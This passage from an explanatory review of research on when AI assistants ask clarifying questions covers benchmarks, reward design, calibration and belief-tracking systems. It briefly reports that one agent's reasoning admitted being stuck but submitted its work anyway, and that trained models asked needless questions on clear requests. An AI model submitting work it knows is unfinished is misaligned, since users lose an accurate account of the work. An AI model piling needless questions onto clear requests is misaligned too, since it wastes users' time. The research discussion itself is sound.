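| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Programming | 88% | 7% | 38% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Programming | 69% | 12% | 36% | 28% |

Results from Elfeki and colleagues. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

The fall from 91% to 38% makes Claude look worse at asking than it was, because an agent has to close every gap to solve a task. Suppose an agent has a 62% chance of asking about each of four gaps, and its misses are independent. It will close all four in 15% of attempts, and will do so at least once in three attempts 38% of the time. Claude's success rate is therefore about what one would expect from a model that asks about most gaps but seldom about all of them. GPT-5.3-Codex has a more basic problem, since it asked about fewer than one gap in six on the database tasks.

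Claude asked about 63% of the gaps in database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it could just read the task. An assistant that asks all its questions at the start, before exploring, will miss most gaps of this kind.

The researchers also had a language model classify more than 3,600 failed attempts. The two GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs without noticing that anything was missing, while Claude noticed more often. In 45% of Claude's failures in one of the three categories, its written reasoning acknowledged that it was stuck, but it submitted its work anyway. The analysis includes attempts in which the agents had no way to ask, so not all of these failures reflect a decision not to ask.

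On the programming tasks, Claude asked about only 36% of the planted gaps, and 72% of its questions were irrelevant by the benchmark's standard. That standard is narrow, because the simulated colleague rejects any question that doesn't concern a planted gap, even one that a real colleague might find sensible.

When a model asks depends at least partly on its training. Elfeki and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for questions about missing information and penalized it for other questions. After this training, it asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa.

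Developers have given agents ways to ask. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a tool for asking the user questions, and its competitors Codex and Cursor have interactive modes. The benchmark is good evidence that such a tool isn't enough by itself. But it can't show how often agents need to ask questions in real work, because it excludes, by design, gaps that an agent could fill by guessing or searching.

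### When asking is the mistake

Many details missing from everyday requests have a sensible default. Someone who asks for a table for two at seven probably means 7 p.m., and a restaurant assistant that checks will only annoy them. Even when the default is less certain, a question takes the user's time. Elfeki and colleagues remark that an agent that asks fifty questions about a task is slower than a person doing the job by hand.

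Being bad at spotting ambiguity is another reason for a model not to ask questions. Suppose 20 of every 100 requests need a clarifying question, and an assistant asks whenever it judges a request ambiguous. With GPT-4o's rates from Su and Cardie's test, it would ask 16 useful questions and about 50 needless ones. If it answered everything directly, it would get some of the 20 wrong, but users might well prefer that. Teaching such a model to ask whenever it judges a request ambiguous would do more harm than good unless its judgement improved first.

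When a user's preference is uncertain, the assistant can also do something other than ask or guess. It can offer a three-star hotel next to a four-star one, an approach that more than a quarter of people preferred in such cases. Or it can book a room with free cancellation and tell the user what it assumed.

Asking is pointless when every answer would lead to the same action, as with the wine question at the two restaurants. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognize these cases. In one kind of task, a group is choosing an apartment, and the model doesn't know which of two apartments one member prefers. The model should ask if the answer could change the group's best choice, and otherwise make that choice without asking. In other tasks, the group's goal is unclear. In still others, no apartment meets the group's limits on rent and commuting, and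 the model should propose the smallest permitted change to those limits.

The benchmark has 4,320 tasks in pairs. In each pair, one task calls for action and the other calls for a question or a change of limits. Exact programs computed the correct decisions. GPT-6 Astra got 92.6% of the tasks right, and 303 of its 321 errors came in tasks where it should have acted. It failed 14% of those tasks but less than 1% of the others. Claude Sonnet 5 showed the same imbalance, with failure rates of about 22% and 4%.

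This looks like the opposite of the earlier findings, in which models acted on a doubtful preference without asking. The difference is probably partly that the prompt here lists asking as one of the possible decisions and makes the missing preference obvious. In the reunion conversation, the user only gives a hint, and nobody mentions that the model can ask a question. The *ClarifyMT-Bench* models also had to choose explicitly between asking and answering, and many of them asked too much. But the coding agents had a tool for asking questions and still didn't ask about most of the gaps in the programming tasks, so having the option isn't enough if a model doesn't first notice that something is missing.

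Small changes to the answer format also affected the models' decisions. On a subset of 2,160 tasks, Li and colleagues specified which fields the answer should contain, and Astra's accuracy rose from 92.6% to 94.6%. It reached 97.6% when the model also had to give evidence for its decision, such as the best action under each possible preference. With the same changes, Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy rose from 85.7% to 90.6% and then to 94.2%. Claude Sonnet 5 did worse when it had to pick from four ready-made answers, and its needless interventions nearly doubled, so choosing from a list isn't always easier for a model than writing its own reply.

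Asking for such evidence makes sense, because if a model writes down the same apartment for both possible answers, that shows the missing preference makes no difference. A hotel assistant could make the same comparison before interrupting the user. The apartment tasks make this easy because they leave only one comparison open and list every option. For the reunion, the assistant would first have to think of the possible answers itself and estimate how much more the user might be willing to spend.

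## What causes the weaknesses and what repairs them

An assistant may act on a doubtful preference because the people who rated its replies during training liked immediate answers better than questions, or because its developers judged it by tests that reward guessing. A program that only continues text may also have no need to keep track of what a person might want. Each explanation predicts that a particular change will help, so researchers can test it by making that change. But a repair that works doesn't prove the cause, because a change can help even if its absence didn't cause the problem.

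### Ratings of single replies

After a language model has learned to predict the next word well, developers put it through post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and write replies that people rate highly. A rater typically reads a conversation and compares candidates for the next reply, and training makes the better-rated one more likely. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, speculate that this is why models seldom ask clarifying questions. Such a question helps only after the user has answered it, and the rater never sees that part of the conversation.

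Suppose a company has two offices and a user asks for a hotel near "the office". Sixty percent of the raters have the downtown office in mind, and 40% the one at the airport. If the assistant books a downtown hotel, it satisfies that 60% immediately. If it asks which office, nobody has a hotel yet, so many raters will prefer the booking, even though asking would let the assistant satisfy all of them one exchange later.

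This explains the weakness only if raters prefer replies that answer over replies that ask, and training passes that preference on to the model. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence on both points. In UltraFeedback, a synthetic collection of rated replies, 13.8% of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. The researchers trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on these ratings and saved ten versions along the way. Each version wrote the supporter's next message at many points in 100 emotional-support conversations between people. The longer the model had trained, the less it agreed with the human supporters about when to clarify something (correlation −0.78) or ask a follow-up question (−0.70). Earlier training on examples of good replies had no such effect.

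Follow-up questions fell from 20% of the model's messages to 16% after preference training. But the model clarified something in only 0.5% of its messages before this training and 0.9% after it, compared with 3.1% for the human supporters, so most of the shortfall existed before any ratings were used. The model may have learned this from its examples of good replies, since the assistant asked a question in only 12% of them.

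Ratings from real people seem to have a similar effect. Shaikh and colleagues also examined Llama models that other researchers had trained on human feedback. Clarifications, follow-up questions and acknowledgements became 7% or 12% rarer on average, depending on the training method, and agreement with the human supporters fell by about 40%.

If single-reply ratings are the problem, rating a question by the answers it leads to should help. Zhang and colleagues tested this with factual questions that people had interpreted in different ways. A model wrote several clarifying questions, and simulated users who each wanted a different answer replied to them. The model then gave its final answers, and a clarifying question rated well if those answers were the ones the users wanted. For comparison, they trained the same model with ratings from an existing reward model, a program that predicts how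 people would rate single replies.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of clarifying questions only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Plus ratings of the question alone | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Plus ratings of the answers it led to | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Zhang and colleagues scored the final answers out of 100 for how well they matched what users wanted. Every version always asked one question.

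Ratings of the question alone hardly helped two of the three models, while ratings of the outcome helped all three by at least five points, as the explanation predicts. But the two kinds of rating differ in the information they used as well as in their timing. The outcome ratings used the correct answers, which the reward model didn't have, and this may be why they worked better.

The simulated users also knew the answer they were looking for, unlike a real user who asks who won a match. The researchers discarded any reply that contained the answer, but the remaining replies could still hint at it. Llama 2's score rose from 31.0 to 38.3 even on questions with a single meaning, where there was nothing to clarify. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help in general, but hints would also raise the score.

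These models always asked, so the table shows only that they learned to ask better questions. Another version could choose between asking and answering. With Llama 2, the outcome ratings raised how often this version responded with a question of its own from 12% to 56%. But it was only slightly better than chance at recognizing when to ask. Its choices matched human judgements of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% if it had asked just as often but at random.

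Other researchers had already tried to judge questions by their results. STaR-GATE (2024) repeatedly trained a model on whichever of its own questions made a good final response more likely. A similar scoring method from Zhang and colleagues beat the reward model's ratings for two of their three models. According to *BALAR* (Echarghaoui, Wu and Fox, 2026), CollabLLM (2025) simulates how the rest of a conversation might go and rewards a reply for the outcome of the whole collaboration.

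### Paying a model to ask

Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, rewarded a model directly for asking about missing information. They had a language model remove or blur details in exam questions and list its changes. During training, a judge model played the user, checked the model's clarifying questions against this list and awarded points.

| What the model does | Points |
|---|---|
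| Answers before the last turn | −2 |
| Asks about none of the missing details | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of them | 0.8 |
| Asks about all of them | 1 |
| Gives the right answer on the last turn | 1 |
| Gives a wrong answer on the last turn | −1 |
| Is still asking on the last turn | −2 |

The rewards used by Zhao and colleagues.

They used these rewards to train Qwen2.5 7B and tested it on AskBench, their collection of altered exam questions. When details were missing, the trained model obtained all of them before answering in 68% of cases, up from 21%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 did so in about 12%. A model without this training reached 50% when prompted to ask supplementary questions before answering, so part of the improvement doesn't require training.

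The trained model's accuracy also rose, from 33% to 62%, but asking better questions may not be the only reason. The training evidently also taught it something about answering medical questions, since its accuracy on ordinary medical exam questions with no information missing rose from 65% to 94%, about the same as the much larger Gemini's.

The model also started asking too many questions. On a separate set of tasks, it asked questions on 94% of the vague ones, up from 65%, but answered only 62.5% of the clear ones directly, down from 100%. The published rates fit a sample of 17 vague tasks and 8 clear ones, in which case the model asked needless questions on three clear tasks. That sample would be tiny, but the result is unsurprising given the reward table. Answering before the last turn loses two points even if the request is clear, while a needless question loses only 0.8. Zhang and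 colleagues avoid this incentive by preferring the direct answer whenever it does as well as a question.

Rewards can therefore change how often a model asks questions within one round of training, as they also did for the coding agents that Elfeki and colleagues trained. This fits the idea that earlier rewards discouraged questions, but we would see the same effect if the model had never learned to ask because its training examples contained so few questions.

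### Scores that reward guessing

An exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one rewards guessing. A model with a 30% chance of being right averages 0.3 points by guessing and gets nothing for answering "I don't know." It also gets nothing for a clarifying question, because an exam has nobody to answer it. If developers use these scores to choose models and training methods, they will tend to choose ones that never express uncertainty. *INFOGATHERER* (2026) makes the related argument that current training encourages confident responses to all questions, including incomplete ones.

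A score can discourage guessing by subtracting points for mistakes. Suppose a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability p then expects to earn

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

by answering, which is more than zero only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.9, a mistake costs nine points, and the model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure.

Stated confidence needs to be scored separately, because a model can give the right answer and still misjudge how sure it should be. One option is the Brier score, the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A model that is right 60% of the time scores 0.24 on average if it reports 60% confidence and 0.33 if it reports 90%. Reporting 60% gives it the best average score. Ordinary right-or-wrong scoring gives the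 same mark in both cases, so it doesn't reward calibration.

Training to predict the next word also penalizes overconfidence, because the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word. This may be why models tend to be well calibrated before post-training. Zhang and colleagues, citing OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, write that models lose this calibration when developers train them on human ratings.

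That before-and-after comparison fits the rating explanation at least as well as the scoring explanation, because human raters who like confident wording could have the same effect without any exam. Reasoning models are a more serious problem for the scoring explanation. Developers commonly train them by rewarding right answers, so if such rewards were the main cause of overconfidence, these models should be among the worst calibrated. Yet they were the best calibrated of the models that Michael and colleagues tested. Perhaps working through a problem in writing exposes weaknesses in the answer, and this outweighs any harm from the rewards.

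Schwager and colleagues came closest to testing the repair on preferences. They gave a small model extra training on news readers' reactions, which nearly eliminated its calibration error. Such training normally uses the same logarithmic penalty as next-word prediction, which punishes overconfidence, so this improvement would be expected. However, the training also taught the model what readers of that site tend to like, and the experiment didn't include a comparison model trained on the same data with a score that rewards guessing.

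How a test is scored can also change how good a model looks. In one part of AskBench, the user confidently makes false claims along with the question. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 84% of these questions right under the normal rules. Zhao and colleagues also ran a strict version in which the model had to clarify in its first turn and answer in its second. Gemini answered straight away in 387 of 400 cases, and its score fell to 1%. Developers who used only the normal rules would see no reason to change its habit of answering immediately, and there may be no reason to change it for exam questions.

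It is unclear how far this applies to preferences. Exam scoring rewards models for guessing about medicine or mathematics, and they may well carry that habit over to a traveller's taste in hotels, but there is little direct evidence that they do. The models in Luo and colleagues' study often kept asking questions after a user had declined to clarify, which doesn't fit a general habit of guessing.

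### A separate record of what the person might want

A model can continue a conversation by producing a plausible next word, without keeping a list of what the user might want and how likely each possibility is. But without something like that list, it can't work out which question would be most informative. If this is the problem, a separate program that keeps the list should help. OPEN, which used a set of imaginary readers, was one such program. BALAR, a newer one built by Echarghaoui and colleagues, can extend its list during the conversation.

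Given a hotel request, BALAR would have a language model list the ways in which the request is unclear before asking the user anything. One might be whether price, location or quiet matters most to the user. The model labels each possibility "likely", "neutral" or "unlikely", and a program turns the labels into probabilities. If the labels are worth 4, 2 and 1 points, and the model labels price likely, location neutral and quiet unlikely, their probabilities are 57%, 29% and 14%.

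The model then writes some questions, each with a short list of possible answers that the user never sees, and labels how likely each kind of user is to give each answer. For "Would you accept a longer commute to save money?", it might label "yes" likely and "no" unlikely for a user who cares most about price, do the reverse for one who cares most about location, and label both answers neutral for one who cares most about quiet. The program uses these labels to calculate each question's expected information gain and asks the question with the highest.

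Users reply in their own words, for example "Probably, if it isn't too far." The model labels how well this reply fits each answer on its list, perhaps "likely" for yes and "neutral" for no. The program then uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of price from 57% to 65%. A firm yes, labelled "likely" for yes and "unlikely" for no, would have raised it to 70%. The labels are crude, but they never let a single careless answer rule anything out.

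BALAR stops when one final answer is probable enough or when it has used up its questions. Before each question, it checks whether its best remaining question could reduce the uncertainty enough in the turns left. If not, the model proposes another way the request is unclear, such as whether the user needs step-free access, and writes questions about that.

### What the trackers gained

Echarghaoui and colleagues tested BALAR on detective cases, puzzles and medical diagnosis, but not on preferences. In the medical test, BALAR questioned a simulated patient in each of 140 cases and chose a diagnosis. With the open model Qwen2.5 32B, it was right in 73.6% of cases, compared with 83.6% when the model received all the patient's information at the start. It beat the best alternative by 30.5% in relative terms, which implies that the alternative was right in about 56% of cases. The relative gains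 were 14.6% for the detective cases and 38.5% for the puzzles.

These figures use the settings that scored best on the test itself. When the researchers chose the settings on half of the cases and tested them on the other half, BALAR still led in four of six comparisons. BALAR's accuracy also depends heavily on the model that fills in the labels. In the medical test, it was 50.7% with the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and 62.1% with the 14-billion-parameter version.

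The researchers also removed parts of the system, with a limit of ten questions per case.

| Version | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Full system | 67.9% |
| Language model picks the next question | 61.4% |
| No new possibilities added during the conversation | 58.6% |
| Random choice of the next question | 52.1% |

Results for BALAR in the study by Echarghaoui and colleagues.

Each figure has a standard error of about four points, so the difference between using the formula and using the language model to judge questions could be due to chance. The larger drop when BALAR couldn't add possibilities suggests that its first list was often incomplete. Every tracker shares this weakness. If the user needs step-free access and that isn't on the list, asking more questions about price will make the system more confident without making it more useful.

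The tracker in *INFOGATHERER* deals with a different problem, evidence too vague to turn into probabilities. Suppose that, according to a medical textbook, a cough suggests flu or COVID. A Bayesian tracker must split the probability between them. *INFOGATHERER* uses Dempster–Shafer theory, which lets it assign belief to "flu or COVID" as a pair and leave the split open until the patient reveals more. The tracker first asks questions that break up such groups, then questions that decide between single possibilities.

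| Method | Law, GPT-5 nano | Medicine, GPT-5 nano | Law, Qwen3 32B | Medicine, Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model asks or answers as it sees fit | 17.1% | 41.6% | 15.4% | 39.2% |
| Model plans by simulating replies | 32.8% | 63.8% | 60.8% | 59.5% |
| Tracker with ordinary probabilities | 61.3% | 67.5% | 57.9% | 64.2% |
| *INFOGATHERER* | 66.5% | 69.3% | 64.3% | 68.1% |

Correct final answers in *INFOGATHERER*.

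The two trackers did well, but the size of their advantage depends on what they are compared with. The law questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25%, and a model that scores 17% is a weak baseline. *INFOGATHERER* scored 3 to 34 points higher than the planning method but only 2 to 6 points higher than the tracker with ordinary probabilities. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from keeping some kind of organized record, together with the textbooks and legal sources that both trackers used. Both also started with the correct answer on their list, which isn't guaranteed when a system has to find out what somebody wants.

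In *CLAIM*, Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026) used a record of uncertainty to produce training examples, then discarded it. They gave each request to five language models, grouped the answers by meaning and calculated the entropy of the groups. One differing answer is enough to exceed their threshold, so the test checks whether all five answers agree. Another model judged whether the request was complete, and a separate one resolved any conflict between that judgment and the entropy test. For each unclear request, they generated three clarifying questions, simulated a reply to each, and kept the question whose reply produced the most agreement among the five models' answers.

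They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 10,000 such examples. On CLAMBER, a test of whether requests need clarification, it was right 65% of the time, compared with 53% for Qwen3 8B without this training. Choosing questions by information gain raised the share of cases in which the model asked about the right missing detail from 43–51% to 55–72%, depending on the test. Experts and ordinary users preferred its replies to those of other models more often than not, though the advantage was smaller against larger models.

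Disagreement between models is an imperfect sign that a request is unclear. Five models may disagree about an obscure fact that the user couldn't clear up, or they may all answer as if a traveller wants the cheapest room. In the second case, the entropy is zero, so *CLAIM*'s signal misses the kind of unstated preference that an assistant should ask about.

BED-LLM's smaller advantage on films than in Twenty Questions suggests that trackers may help less with tastes than the medical and legal results imply.

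### Teaching a model to do without the tracker

Training experiments suggest that models can learn to ask better questions without a separate record, so the lack of one may not be why they ask poor questions. In *Learning to Ask Informative Questions*, Mazzaccara, Testoni and Bernardi (2024) had Llama 2 7B play a guessing game with eight items. On each turn, the model wrote several questions and judged which items each question would fit, so that a program could calculate their information gain. The researchers then trained the model to prefer questions that split the items evenly over less informative ones.

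On new items from the same categories, the model won 69% of games at the first attempt, up from 57%, and its average information gain per question rose from 0.34 bits to 0.45. On a harder set of 29 mixed items, it won 31% of games, up from 17%, although its questions became slightly less informative. Training only on the best questions, without poor ones for comparison, reduced the success rate on the eight-item games to 47%. The model had supplied all the judgements itself, so it already had the knowledge it needed to ask better questions.

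Echarghaoui and colleagues did something similar with BALAR's medical conversations. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to write a short summary of what BALAR believed and then BALAR's next question, without running BALAR's calculation. Before training, the model typically asked only two or three different questions in 25 turns and repeated itself the rest of the time. After training, it asked five to seven different questions.

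| Llama 3.1 8B as questioner | Qwen2.5 32B picks the diagnosis | Llama picks the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 67.5% | 52.9% |
| Trained to copy BALAR | 72.9% | 63.5% |
| Then trained to prefer questions BALAR rated highly | 74.8% | 62.9% |
| Or then rewarded for reducing uncertainty | 75.6% | 63.9% |

Correct diagnoses after 25 questions in the study by Echarghaoui and colleagues.

With Qwen picking the diagnosis, the best version did about as well as BALAR. The calculation was therefore useful for training but not essential during the conversation, though the trained model still wrote a summary of its beliefs. Qwen also made much better use of the same conversations than Llama did.

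The untrained model's 67.5% also raises doubts about BALAR's large gain over its competitors. The best competitor scored about 56% with Qwen, less than Qwen scored after reading a few repetitive questions from a much smaller model. Differences in the prompts may account for some of the gap, but the competitors seem to have been weaker than they needed to be.

Models that have a record may also fail to act on it. Gemma failed to use the correct probabilities in its prompt, and other models failed to use a summary of which preferences were in doubt. Training on educated guesses taught Gemma to do better. Models can learn to form and use beliefs about the user, even though next-word prediction doesn't require it.

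### Matching causes to weaknesses

Single-reply ratings are the most plausible reason why models seldom ask clarifying questions. The evidence comes from the ratings themselves, from a model's behaviour during training and from a repair that changed only the training. These ratings explain poor questions less well, because a rater comparing two clarifying questions can often tell which is better without seeing the answer. People in Rothe and colleagues' study could likewise recognize a good question that they hadn't thought of.

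The more likely cause of poor questions is that ordinary training never rewards a question for how much it reveals. Mazzaccara and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and Echarghaoui and colleagues all got better questions by using information gain to choose what a model was trained to imitate or prefer. A tracker has much the same effect because it calculates information gain for the model.

Difficulty with uncertainty includes two separate problems, overconfidence on factual questions and failure to learn from evidence about a user. Scores that reward guessing may explain some of the overconfidence, although the good calibration of reasoning models suggests that such scores aren't the main cause. They also don't explain why most of the models in the flight task learned almost nothing after the first round, since using the evidence should have improved their guesses. That failure fits better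 with the idea that the models hadn't needed to keep beliefs about a user, and training on a Bayesian program's guesses repaired much of it.

None of the explanations accounts well for the difficulty with mental states. UserHarness showed that keeping a record of what each character had seen helped models with stories, but the records in BALAR and *INFOGATHERER* cover facts about the user, not the user's beliefs. If raters like corrections, ratings might explain why models correct a user's false belief instead of acknowledging it, but nobody has isolated that effect. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to deal with false claims. It corrected every false claim before answering in 89% of cases, up from 19%, but it also asked needless questions in 46%. Such training makes a model better at noticing that a user is wrong, but it doesn't teach the model to work out what the user wanted because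 of the mistake, as in the case of the hotel near the old office.

Another limitation is that almost all these repairs were tested with language models playing the users. A simulated patient has a list of facts to answer from and will answer 25 questions without tiring. A real person planning a trip may tire after three, and may not have decided how much a quiet room is worth. OPEN is the main exception among the trackers, but its advantage with real people came from simple choices between articles.

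A cleaner test of the causes would train two copies of one model on ratings from the same group of real users. The users would rate the first copy's replies as they read them and the second copy's only after finishing the task. If the second copy asked questions more often, and mainly when its users' wishes were unclear, the timing of the ratings would be the likely reason. If it asked more often but not mainly in those cases, as Llama 2 did, it would still need another way to learn when a question is worth the user's time.
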